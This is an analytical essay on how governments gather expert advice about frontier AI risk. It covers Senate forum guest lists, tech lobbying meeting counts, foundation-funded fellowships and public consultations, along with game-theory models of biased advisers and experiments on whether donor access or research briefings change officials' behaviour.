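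Over the whole series, the guests were more varied than that first list suggested. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists who came. Unions had 15 of the 165 guests, or 9%, with 13 of the 127 at the first seven forums and one at each of the last two. That is about four times their share of congressional witnesses since 1960. But the balance varied a lot by subject. The ninth forum, on national security, had 21 guests, most of them from technology and defence, with two civil-liberties groups and one union to offer opposing views.

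The eighth forum was about extreme risk, so it best shows how the Senate heard the disagreement among experts. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, names Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Aleksander Madry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness. It also names Bengio and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about loss of control. Miller lists 17 guests: seven from companies or investment firms, six from universities and think tanks, three from other nonprofits and one from a union federation.

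Schumer opened by asking each guest for their probability of doom and their probability of hope, in thirty seconds or less. Bourgon gave a figure in the double digits. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared the risk to that of physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Russell refused to treat the question as a forecast, because people can still decide what happens. He told Miller afterwards that several guests had said zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest.

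If Russell remembered correctly, the choice of guests largely settled the answers, which is worrying. But this is one participant's account of a closed meeting, and he was on one side of the argument. Amodei's published estimate also shows that people with a large stake in an AI company do not always answer zero. Seventeen people are too few to measure opinion across a field, since even a random sample of that size could easily miss by 20 percentage points. Only two senators besides the four hosts attended any part of the session, although congressional staff filled the room.

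### Meetings in private

Outsiders can read witness lists, but what they can learn about private meetings depends on each country's disclosure rules. Most meeting counts based on these disclosures cover technology policy in general, not just AI.

In the European Union, lobbyists declare their spending in a register, and the European Commission publishes the meetings its senior members and officials hold with them. Transparency International EU's *Deep pockets open doors* found almost 13,000 organisations on the register, which together declared spending €1.6 billion to €2.4 billion a year. Google was the largest corporate spender, at €5.75 million. Digital policy was the most lobbied subject under Jean-Claude Juncker, Commission president from 2014 to 2019, with 3,363 meetings. It accounted for 20% of meetings in the part of his successor's term that the count covers. Google, Facebook and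 Microsoft were among the ten companies with the most recorded meetings.

Google's declared budget was well under 1% of the total, so spending alone is a poor guide to who gets access. The figures predate most of the debate over frontier AI, but they show that three large technology companies already had frequent access to the Commission when that debate began.

More recent figures come from Britain, where Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted 161 meetings between the government and technology representatives from July to December 2024, about six a week. Ministers met Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft 90 times, and senior officials in two departments met the same companies 47 times. Two lobby groups, TechUK and the Startup Coalition, accounted for the other 24. The total may leave out some of the meetings that mattered most for frontier AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic are not among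 the five companies. It also includes meetings unrelated to frontier AI.

Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) gives a narrower count, covering AI-related lobbying of UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament. There were 42 such contacts in 2022, and an eleven-fold rise over three years implies about 460 in 2025. Some growth was inevitable, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022 and governments then started writing AI policy in earnest. Ministers also request meetings themselves.

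None of these totals comes with a count of the same ministers' meetings with independent researchers, which would be the most useful comparison. If ministers met university researchers just as often per expert, 161 meetings would be a sign of a busy government rather than of unequal access.

The published records also miss powerful people who are not ministers. The Guardian's *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses* reported that Varun Chandra, a business adviser at 10 Downing Street, met executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta between October 2024 and October 2025. They discussed regulation and AI, among other things, and Chandra offered to help one executive meet the prime minister. At the time, the government was trying to attract investment in data centres with energy subsidies and easier planning permission. A talk about electricity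 prices is lobbying, but it may neither inform nor mislead an adviser about whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A later section covers the evidence on whether such access changes decisions.

### Fellowships and think tanks

Like companies, Open Philanthropy, a US foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has paid to put people near policymakers. It treats catastrophic risk from AI as one of its main causes, and it gave the founding grant for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The centre's staff appear in both Senate records. Helen Toner testified at the last of the six hearings, Huey-Meei Chang attended the eighth forum and Anna Puglisi attended the ninth. The foundation also backed the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for fellows to work on technology policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think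 tanks.

Politico brought the arrangement to wide attention in October 2023. Critics argue that a fellow has better access than any witness, who gets five minutes to speak. A fellow may work in a senator's office for a year, write the briefing and suggest whom to invite. A funder that pays for many fellows and chooses them for their views can make a minority opinion look like the consensus. Critics also complained that talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, and that the rules it inspired might favor the largest developers.

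Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows. The placements can also be defended on practical grounds. Congress has had no technology office of its own since 1995, and judging by the witness data, committees without technical help seem to invite fewer researchers. A fellow with a technical background may fill that gap better than a company's lobbyist.

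The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A funder that leaves every individual choice to others can still shape the result through which organisations it supports and who is drawn to apply. But a grant doesn't show what its recipients believe. Chang, for instance, specialises in Chinese science and technology. To find out whether the fellowships make Congress's picture of expert opinion more or less accurate, someone would have to survey the fellows, using the same questions that AI Impacts or the Forecasting Research Institute put to the wider field.

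### Who writes in

A public consultation has no gatekeeper, so in principle any expert can respond, but the mix of people who do varies considerably by country. The table compares the three consultations that Aaronson and Moreno studied with the witnesses that Ban and colleagues studied.

| | US Congress, 1960–2018 | US consultation, 2024 | Australian consultation, 2023 | Colombian consultation, 2024 |
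|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations | 17% | 12% | 30% | 25% |
| Universities and think tanks | 8% | 8% | 15% | 58% |
| Individuals | 3% | 74% | 36% | 1% |
| Number classified | 732,021 | 326 | 447 | 73 |

Academics appear to dominate the debate in Colombia partly because the consultation form asked people which sector they worked in. A professor who replied was counted under academia, while an American professor who wrote in privately would count as an individual. Timing probably mattered too. The Colombian ministry released a draft of its AI plan two days before the consultation opened, did not attach it to the call for comments, and closed the form after little more than a week, which gave people who already followed the subject a large advantage.

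The American consultation was about open models, whose weights (the numerical settings that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. It had nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Of the 241 individuals who replied, 81 gave no name. These anonymous respondents strongly favoured open models. Some mentioned a job, such as artist or systems engineer, but an official could not have checked whether they belonged to any group of experts, or whether one person had replied twice.

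Australia made more effort to reach people, with a two-month consultation and 12 live events. The events had 549 participants, and 510 people sent written submissions, though some may have done both. The 64 people who took part in ministerial roundtables could talk to a minister directly. The government released no details about participants in the events or roundtables, so Aaronson and Moreno could not establish who they were. The written submissions, which involved the least personal contact, were therefore the best documented part of the consultation.

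### What they cite

Consultations also record the evidence people give officials, and this record gives less support to a common theory about industry influence. The theory, which scholars call "information capture", is that companies can gain control of a regulator's decision by sending it so much technical material that nobody else can keep up. If this were happening through public comments on AI, company submissions should contain the most research.

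Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found that companies cited fewer sources than most other types of commenter. They used a language model to extract every source cited in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten US federal agencies. Companies sent 709 of the comments, more than any other type of commenter. But comments from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as company comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Only private individuals cited fewer sources than companies did.

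Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate companies did, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies describe their experience and associations make the legal case. Judging industry's contribution from company comments alone would therefore miss much of its legal argument.

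The researchers also checked how often commenters cited their own organisation's work, expecting companies to do so most. About half of company comments did, but no type of commenter stood out reliably once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. Of the 779 commenters in this analysis, 38 produced 55% of all self-citations. These were 13 civil-society groups, ten companies, nine universities and six trade associations. An official looking for independent evidence in the comments would learn more by checking for these heavy self-citers than by separating industry from everyone else.

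There are good reasons not to take the study as clearing the companies. Tran and colleagues counted citations without examining how commenters used them, and a comment can be full of technical detail and cite nothing. Companies mostly cited websites, a category that can include both news stories and developers' own technical reports. Frontier developers publish many of their test results on their own sites, so the category that looks weakest may include some of the most important evidence about their models. The study also groups frontier developers with every other business that commented, and a regional bank worried about compliance costs has little reason to cite machine-learning papers.

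The sample also favours organised groups. The researchers began with 13,698 comments and dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, at least 8,327 of them from individuals. The study also doesn't track what happened to the evidence after the agency received it. Companies that can make their case to a minister in person may not need to cite many sources in a public comment.

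## When can a government learn from advisers who want something?

The worked example of selection bias assumed that all 60 experts who got a hearing gave their honest opinions. But many people who advise governments on AI want a particular decision. A developer may prefer lighter rules, and a campaign group stricter ones. Since the early 1980s, economists and political scientists have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another, to work out how much an official can learn from such people. The answer depends heavily on whether the official can check what the adviser says.

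### Claims nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an adviser who knows the truth and a decision-maker who does not. The adviser can send any message without penalty, and nobody can verify it. Economists call such messages cheap talk. In the simplest version, applied here to AI, the danger from a new model lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A minister wants the strictness of the rules to match the danger exactly. The adviser wants the rules stricter than that by a fixed amount b, the bias, and both know this. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the strictness they wanted and the strictness they got.

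Suppose the adviser wants the minister to think the danger is 0.1 higher than it is (b = 0.1), and the minister at first believes the adviser's figures. If the true danger is 0.3, the adviser says 0.4. The minister learns to subtract 0.1, so the adviser starts saying 0.5. Each correction leads to more exaggeration, and exact figures become useless. The adviser can still honestly report a rough grade, such as low or high, because exaggerating by a whole grade would push the minister further than the adviser wants.

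With a bias of 0.1, the adviser can credibly report only two grades. The adviser says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. A minister who hears "low" chooses a strictness of 0.15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "high" chooses 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the adviser would like a strictness of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices. The adviser prefers the minister's response to "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and the response to "high" when it is above, and so never gains by lying.

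The same reasoning makes each grade 4b wider than the one below it. If the narrowest grade has width w, then N grades together cover Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N grades are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

For b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two grades and 1.2 with three, so the adviser can use two grades but not three. For b = 0.25, it reaches 1 with two grades, so the adviser can convey nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the paper's original proof that such graded equilibria exist, but their corrigendum supplies a correct proof, so the theorem stands.

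| Bias b | Most grades possible | Dividing points | Minister's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between the danger and the strictness the minister chooses. These are best cases, since it is always possible that the adviser, expecting to be ignored, says nothing useful and the minister ignores the advice. At b = 0.1, the minister would do better to let the adviser write the rules, although they would be too strict by 0.1 every time. The adviser is also worse off than if the minister could believe an honest report.

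The two grades are not equally precise. When an adviser is known to favour strict rules, "low" narrows the danger to a range 0.3 wide, while "high" leaves a range 0.7 wide. For a developer who wants the rules looser by 0.1, the dividing point moves to 0.7 and "high" becomes the more precise grade, so a minister has reason to take particular notice when a company says its own product is dangerous.

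That inference only works if the minister knows which way the adviser is biased, and people disagree about this for AI developers. If strict rules would favour the largest developers, as critics of the fellowships argue, a biased adviser would give a warning anyway. Thordal-Le Quement models a listener who consults experts one after another, at some cost, without knowing which of them are biased. A biased expert tries to sound like an unbiased one so that the listener will stop consulting others. The listener can end up worse off when more experts are available, when experts are more trustworthy, or when consulting them costs less.

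The model also assumes that the adviser knows the truth, but nobody knows the true risk of extinction. Even a minister who could infer an adviser's beliefs perfectly from their advice would learn only what that adviser believed, and another expert may believe something very different.

Dealing with the same adviser repeatedly can make vague claims more useful. Groll and Ellis (2016) argue that politicians and lobbyists can form unwritten contracts to deal with unverifiable information, so relationships the press calls cronyism may sometimes improve welfare. But Swank (2000), in *Seeking Information*, finds that reputation and penalties for lying do not always make advisers tell the truth. Both work poorly for long-range forecasts about AI, because the politician will probably have left office before anyone can tell whether the advice was good. Swank's alternative is a public agency, whose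 preferences the government can influence. The UK's AI Security Institute is such an agency, although it still depends on developers for access to their models.

### Facts an adviser can prove

An official cannot check a forecast for 2100, but can ask for the records of a test that a company ran last month. In models of such evidence, the adviser can stay silent but cannot lie. Suppose every developer knows how dangerous its model is on the same scale from 0 to 1, can prove the figure, and wants the minister to think the model safe. If everyone in the worse half stayed silent, the minister would put a silent developer's model at about 0.75, the average for that half, so a developer at 0.55 would gain by publishing. Once the better half of the silent group had published, the average for the rest would rise, and more of them would want to publish. This process, called unravelling, continues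 until the minister would take silence to mean that a model is as dangerous as the scale allows.

The argument dates from 1981. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines what it requires of the decision-maker. If the decision-maker thinks strategically and knows both which facts matter and what the adviser wants, a single interested adviser may be enough. The minister has to notice that a test result is missing and assume the worst about it. An official who has never heard of a test for autonomous hacking will not draw any conclusion from a missing result.

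Even a sophisticated listener can fail if the adviser might have nothing to report. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, show that a manager with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one with no news. The size of the effect is easy to work out for the developers. Suppose each has run the test with probability q, and only the developer knows whether it has. The minister's best guess about a silent developer settles at

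t = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q

and every developer with a result worse than t keeps quiet. If half the developers have run the test, t is 0.59. At 90%, it rises only to 0.76, so a developer with a danger of 0.95 still passes for one at 0.76. Even when 99% have run the test, results above 0.91 stay hidden.

Protecting commercial secrets is a second innocent reason to withhold evidence. The Commons business committee could not tell whether the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment was bad news or something a competitor could copy. Giving the committee the full assessment in confidence would remove the commercial reason for withholding it.

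Unravelling also needs a worst case, because the process has to end with a developer that no other developer wants to resemble. Hummel and colleagues prove that full disclosure fails if there is always a worse possibility. A probability of extinction cannot exceed 100%, but there is no known limit to how capable an unreleased model might be.

An adviser can also avoid learning awkward facts in the first place. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015) models an adviser who chooses how closely to study a question before reporting on it. If a less detailed study always costs less, the adviser reports everything they learn, because they would not pay for information they planned to withhold. The minister then hears everything the adviser knows, but the adviser has deliberately limited what they know. Frontier developers do not fit the cost assumption perfectly, because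 they run many tests to improve their products and may accidentally learn things they would never have paid to find out. But for tests that serve no commercial purpose, a duty to disclose results may achieve little without a duty to run the tests.

Many statements from developers fall between cheap talk and proof. For example, an official may be unable to check a company's summary of an internal test today, but a whistleblower could contradict it next year. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers such cases, where an adviser can lie but is worse off for doing so. Legal penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers both give advisers more reason not to lie. Neither does much about sincere forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

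### Consulting a second adviser

When an adviser is biased, a government can ask a second one. In cheap talk, whether this helps depends on what the second adviser wants. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. When both lean the same way, consulting both is never better than consulting one, roughly because the second has no reason to correct the first one's exaggeration. When they lean in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can reveal the whole truth.

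By this logic, to the extent that their interests matched, the three heads of technology companies at the Senate's hearing on election deepfakes may have told senators little more than one of them could have alone. A hearing with a developer and a campaigner for stricter rules has the right structure, but in the model both of them know the facts. A campaigner who has seen only the published results cannot rebut a false claim about the unpublished ones.

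Asking advisers separately may be simpler, but it can fail. If two developers both want the minister to underestimate the danger, the minister could announce that only the higher estimate will count. As long as one tells the truth, the other cannot gain by giving a lower figure. Battaglini (1999), in a working version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, explains that if experts occasionally make honest mistakes, a disagreement no longer proves that anyone lied. The minister then has to weigh both reports, so a developer can again gain by shading its own. The developers could also agree in advance on the same low figure, which would not be hard for companies that already share a trade association, and neither would have a reason to break the agreement.

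These limits apply to decisions along a single scale, such as how strict the rules should be. Battaglini (2002) finds that with more than one scale, full honesty is generally possible even when the advisers' interests differ greatly from the policymaker's. Suppose a minister must decide both how strictly to test AI models and how much to spend on defending hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks. A developer wants the tests to be too light but agrees with the minister about hospital defences. A security contractor wants to spend too much on defences but has no stake in the tests. The minister can set the testing rules from the contractor's report and the defence budget from the developer's. Neither adviser gains by lying, because each report affects only the decision on which that adviser has no conflict with the minister.

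Advisers' interests rarely separate this neatly, but the minister can redraw the two scales to fit almost any pair of biases, however large, as long as the biases do not lie along the same line. The method still works if there is a small chance of error and, when losses are squared distances as above, if the advisers collude. It does not apply to two advisers who differ only in wanting stricter or looser versions of the same rule, which is a problem for hearings that set people who want to slow AI against people who want to speed it up.

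For frontier AI, the harder condition to meet is that both advisers must know everything relevant. In the example, the contractor has to know how dangerous the developer's model is, but in practice the developer knows this best. If both advisers rely on the same misleading test, they will give the minister the same wrong answer even when they report honestly. The minister also has to know the direction of each adviser's bias.

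Opposing interests also help when advisers can prove their claims. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition alone is generally not enough for a naive or poorly informed listener, but that the listener needs to know less when the parties' interests are strongly opposed, because each has reason to reveal what the other hides. Battaglini gives the example of the 1977 House debate on the Clean Air Act, in which environmental groups presented evidence on health and almost ignored the economy, while the car industry talked mostly about jobs. Together they gave the House a good deal of information. Environmental groups could measure air pollution without the car industry's permission, but an outside group often cannot test an AI company's internal model.

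Gentzkow and Kamenica give a general condition under which competing persuaders reveal at least as much as colluding ones would. The condition concerns what information each persuader can produce, and it holds whatever each of them wants. This is a reason to give critics access to models rather than only seats at a hearing. But Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* that having more advisers can mean less information if disclosure takes money or effort. Each adviser may expect other people's evidence to convince the listener anyway, and so not provide their own.

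### Paying advocates for each side

The advisers discussed so far mostly had their information already. Usually, though, someone has to be paid to find it, and Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that paying two partisans can be better than paying one neutral investigator. Their argument applies when the government can reward people based on the decision it makes, but not directly for how hard they looked.

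Suppose a government can restrict a new model, subsidise it, or leave policy unchanged. A search for evidence supporting restriction succeeds half the time, as does a search for evidence supporting a subsidy. If both kinds turn up, they cancel out and policy stays the same. An investigator who is paid only when policy changes has a 50% chance of payment after searching for one kind of evidence. Searching for both gives the same chance, because exactly one kind turns up half the time, so the investigator has no reason to do the second search. Suppose instead that each side has its own advocate, who is paid only if that side wins. If the other side searches, an advocate who also searches has a 25% chance of payment, and one who does not has none. Both will therefore search if the reward is large enough.

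This is a good argument for institutions like courts, where each side can call evidence and a judge decides. It applies poorly to AI policy because the advocates' budgets are so unequal and the government does not set their pay. A company gains financially if the minister does not restrict its model, while a researcher who finds evidence for restricting it may gain nothing. A lack of evidence for restrictions may then only mean that nobody had the money to look. Public funding and secure access for the weaker side could make the comparison fairer, as later designs for panels with assigned advocates try to do.

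Advocates are also unlikely to search for evidence that serves neither side. If a developer and a critic both assume that dangerous systems will come from large companies, neither has a reason to investigate small ones. The government would need someone else to look for what both sides miss.

### Paying to be heard

All these arguments assume that the adviser gets a meeting. When politicians have time for only a few meetings, money can influence who gets one. One explanation is that a campaign contribution can signal that the donor's goals are similar to the politician's. Politicians learn more from people with similar goals, who have less reason to mislead them, so the signal makes the donor more useful to talk to.

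In Cotton's *Informational Lobbying and Competition for Access*, interest groups bid for a politician's time with contributions. Each bid reveals something about the quality of the group's information, so the politician learns about every group, including those that don't win a meeting. Limits on contributions make the bids less revealing, so the politician learns less.

How much a bid for access reveals about the strength of a bidder's evidence depends on the bidder's budget and what it stands to gain. A company with thin evidence might pay a lot to defend a profitable product. A university team with strong evidence of a danger might have no budget for access and nothing to gain from a change in the law. A politician who judged them by their bids would conclude that the university had little useful evidence. If a catastrophe is unlikely but would affect everybody, most of the people at risk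 will not bid at all.

Better access does not necessarily leave rich groups better off. In *Pay-to-play politics* (Cotton 2012), rich groups do get more access, but an earlier version of the model (Cotton 2010) shows that a politician who chooses strategically whom to see can also extract more money from them. Limits on contributions do not necessarily make policy less skewed, either.

That conclusion is less reassuring for AI because it depends on the politician charging for the meeting. In Britain, a company that wants to see a minister mainly pays for its own public-affairs staff, and the minister collects nothing that would offset the company's advantage. A promise to build data centres might serve the same purpose as a charge, but it would also give the minister a reason to agree with the company.

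The policy advice from models of money and access can reverse when one assumption changes. In *Clueless Politicians* (Cotton and Li, 2016), a politician decides before lobbying starts how much to learn about an issue. On some issues the politician prefers to stay ignorant, even though learning is free, because an undecided politician attracts larger contributions. Contribution limits reduce this incentive, so they can leave the politician better informed. The two results are compatible, since one concerns what politicians learn from bids and the other concerns what they choose to learn beforehand. A country that set its rules using only one of these results would take a considerable risk.

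Governments sometimes pay to hear experts, rather than experts paying for access. *Policy-advising competition and endogenous lobbies* models both possibilities and finds that stronger competition can turn an expert whom the government used to pay into one who pays for access. Many people offering free advice on AI might have a similar effect on independent consultants who cannot afford to work for nothing.

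### Free staff work for allies

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) reviews decades of evidence that lobbyists concentrate on politicians who already agree with them. Neither persuasion nor vote-buying explains this well. Lobbyists who wanted to change minds would spend most of their time with undecided politicians. Campaign committees also give most to existing supporters, and one of the most careful studies of farm bills implied that an extra $180 or less could buy a vote, which seems implausibly cheap. Congress also regularly invites public-interest groups that have no money to offer.

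Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbying is mostly free labour. Legislators care about several issues, but influencing any of them takes work, and they have too few staff to pursue them all. A lobbyist who supplies policy analysis, political intelligence and draft amendments to an ally lets that ally do more on an issue they already care about. If a lobbyist contributes an hour of work for every hour that a senator's staff spend on AI, 20 staff hours yield 40 hours of work, without any change in the senator's opinions. This also explains why legislators value long reports when a short cue would be enough for them to decide how to vote.

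Under this theory, unequal access can affect policy even if advisers deceive no one. If developers can support ten sympathetic offices and university researchers can support one, the developers' allies in Congress will produce more well-drafted bills and well-prepared questions. A foundation that pays for a fellow to work in a congressional office provides a similar subsidy, although the fellow may also change the legislator's mind.

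The assumption that politicians already have a position is the one most likely to fail for AI. Many legislators probably haven't thought enough about loss of control to be anyone's ally on it. Whoever writes their first briefing may then determine what they believe, which makes free labour hard to separate from persuasion. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change legislators' preferences, but think the conditions for this are relatively uncommon. A new and technical subject seems likely to meet those conditions.

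### Predictions that data could test

Several of these theories make predictions that researchers could check with records that governments already keep or could begin to collect.

- If officials discount advice according to the adviser's interests, a developer's warning should change their estimates more than its reassurance does. Researchers could test this by giving officials identical statements under different names and asking for a probability before and after. If officials suspect that developers want strict rules, the difference should shrink or reverse.
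- A second adviser with the same bias should add little to the first, and one with the opposite bias should add more. A briefing experiment could vary this at random, and could separately vary whether the critic had seen the internal evidence. If the critic's access matters more than their presence, witness lists that balance only opinions are missing the main problem.
- Hummel and colleagues predict different patterns of silence for different motives. A company that only wants to look good should disclose moderately bad news and hide the worst. One whose interests roughly match its audience's should do the opposite, reporting the worst and hiding the moderately bad. They developed this prediction for company earnings, but a regulator could compare AI developers' public safety reports with the confidential risk summaries that California and New York require.
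- If developers avoid learning what they would have to disclose, a new reporting duty should reduce the number of voluntary tests in the areas it covers. Checking this would require logs of which tests companies ran before and after the law, including those they never published.

The theories of access are the easiest to tell apart. If lobbying works by persuasion, lobbyists would mostly contact undecided politicians, who would then change their positions. If it works as free labour, lobbyists would mostly contact allies, who would then introduce more amendments and ask more questions but vote as they would have anyway. Studying votes alone would miss this second kind of influence. A field experiment in Congress, described by the Scholars Strategy Network, found that donors get meetings more readily, but that finding doesn't distinguish between the theories in which money buys access, because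 it would be true under all of them.

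## Does access change what policymakers do?

Unequal access distorts policy only if it changes what policymakers believe or do. Witness lists and meeting records can't show whether it does, because politicians tend to meet people they already agree with. A senator who votes a company's way after ten meetings might have done so without them. Interest groups also donate to their allies, so donors would meet legislators often even if donations had no effect on whom legislators chose to meet. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning advantages at random.

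### Who gets the meeting

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Kalla and Broockman, reports a field experiment on donors' access to Congress. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, emailed the offices of 191 U.S. representatives to seek support for a bill banning a chemical. The representatives were all from one party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill. Each email asked for a meeting with about a dozen of the group's local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices described these members as donors, and the emails to the other 127 described them as constituents. The rest of the email was the same.

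| Most senior person the group met | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Senior people took meetings at 12 of the 64 offices, compared with seven of the 127. That difference is large, but it rests on few meetings. If the label had no effect, chance would produce a gap that big about once in 200 tries. The evidence about members of Congress themselves is weaker, because they took only five meetings in the first group and three in the second. The label hardly changed whether an office held a meeting at all, so simply counting meetings would have missed most of the effect. Offices that thought they were meeting ordinary constituents mostly sent junior staff, some of whom rarely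 handle policy.

Kalla and Broockman could not tell why the label worked. Staff may have hoped for donations, although the email never suggested that anyone had given to that representative. They may also have assumed that donors knew or cared more about the issue, or spoke for other party activists. The experiment also does not show how being a donor compares with being a constituent, because everyone was both.

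The study also shows almost nothing about policy. Only nine of the 191 representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, and the share was the same in both groups. Several offices that eventually cosponsored it had never answered the email. The House never voted on the bill.

Researchers who made a smaller request of local officials found no advantage for donors. In May 2019 they emailed council members in 1,392 municipalities in five US states, asking for copies of every email the member had received in the past week. They randomly varied whether the sender was a frequent voter or a frequent political donor. Donors got replies 1.2 percentage points less often, a difference well within what chance would produce. The margin of error allows for a donor advantage of at most about four points.

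The two results may be compatible. In Congress, too, the donor label made little clear difference to whether an office responded. It changed who in the office gave half an hour of their time, whereas releasing a week of emails, a very basic kind of access, need not take any of a senior official's time. Most municipalities also have a legal duty to release such records. Citing the state's public records law and mentioning a lawyer raised the reply rate by nine percentage points from about 40%, while a record of donations did not help.

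Neither experiment involved an AI company. A developer's head of policy does not have to rely on emailing a scheduler to get a meeting, and an invitation to meet the company's chief executive would attract senior people without any mention of money. The congressional result is more informative about researchers without connections. A university researcher with no standing in Washington who asks for a meeting about AI risk has a fair chance of getting one, but probably with someone who has little say over legislation.

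### What clients pay lobbyists for

Researchers can also measure the value of a contact by what happens when a lobbyist loses one. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, found that the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator fell by 24% when the senator left office. A senator's departure doesn't change what a former aide knows about tax law, so the loss must come from something tied to the senator.

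The same three economists summarise an earlier version of the work in *The Power of K Street*, where they put the loss at about $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist and find that it lasted at least three years. Revenue had not been falling before the senator left and then dropped suddenly, which is evidence against the objection that weak aides work for senators whose careers are already failing, so that both decline together. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes a passage from the working paper reporting that the drop also appeared among former staff of a small group of senators who left unexpectedly. More senior senators were worth more to their former staff.

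These figures measure what clients will pay for, and clients may overestimate what a contact can do. They may also be paying partly for knowledge. A former aide knows which arguments a senator finds persuasive and which local employers the senator worries about, and that knowledge loses its value when the senator leaves office. But this is expertise about a politician, and it would not help the senator judge whether an AI model is dangerous.

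*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) tried to separate lobbyists' connections from their subject knowledge, using records of about 37,000 US federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. No register lists whom a lobbyist knows, so the economists treated a lobbyist's campaign contribution to a politician as a sign of a connection. When politicians moved to new committees, the lobbyists connected to them tended to take up the new committees' subjects. A health lobbyist, for example, might start working on defence because a contact had joined a defence committee. Connected lobbyists and politicians shared more new subjects than unconnected ones did, by between 17% and 77% of the average overlap, depending on what the economists controlled for. The pattern appeared only where the lobbyist and the politician belonged to the same party, and it was stronger among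 lobbyists who did not specialise in any subject.

Bertrand and colleagues also found signs that politicians wanted information. If politicians use specialist lobbyists to learn about a subject, they should be more willing to cross party lines for them, because advisers with opposite biases reveal more. Of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a politician, 17% came from the other party, and the share was about nine percentage points higher among specialists. A pure exchange of favours would not obviously explain this difference. But specialists from the other party made up only 7.6% of a typical politician's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from the politician's own party made up 59.1%.

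Lobbying clients paid more for political contacts than for subject expertise. A lobbying report cost 8% to 10% more if it involved a lobbyist connected to a relevant politician, and 3% to 5% more if it involved a specialist in the subject. A comparison of individual lobbyists showed no premium for specialists. Specialists also didn't earn more when their subject became popular in Congress, because non-specialists moved into it. If the same thing happened when Congress took up AI, many of the people now lobbying on it had political contacts before they learned about AI.

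That inference is uncertain, since the data end in 2008 and people who understand frontier models may be much scarcer than specialists in older subjects. Prices also reflect both scarcity and usefulness. An expert's analysis could change a senator's mind and still be cheap if many other people could have supplied it.

The prospect of a lobbying career may affect access even before staff leave government. Congressional offices that employ staff who later become lobbyists tend to give lobbying firms more access, although other differences between offices may explain both the access and the later careers. AI developers also hire from government, so a register that covers only former officials would miss any extra access that staff give developers before leaving.

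### When officials hear about research

None of these studies measured what politicians believed. The clearest evidence that information can change both beliefs and policy comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which reports experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they revised their beliefs after seeing them. They placed more value on studies with large samples but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

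The second experiment concerned tax reminder letters, which research had shown to be effective. The researchers invited mayors to an information session at a national convention. The mayors heard a presentation and then received a printed summary, according to Columbia Business School. The researchers checked 15 to 24 months later which municipalities were sending the letters. Informing a mayor raised the probability that the municipality sent them by ten percentage points, or about a third, which implies that roughly 30% would have sent them without the session.

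Ten points is a large effect for one presentation, but reminder letters are an easy case. They cost little and bring in revenue, and a mayor can adopt them without upsetting an organised industry. The presenters also had trial results to report and weren't selling anything. A minister deciding whether to restrict a frontier model would hear conflicting advice from people with a lot at stake, and no trial can measure how often such models cause a catastrophe.

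The experiment does show that an adviser can influence policy without a donation or an old friendship. Because officials may listen, as the mayors did, selection bias in which experts reach a government risks biasing its policies.

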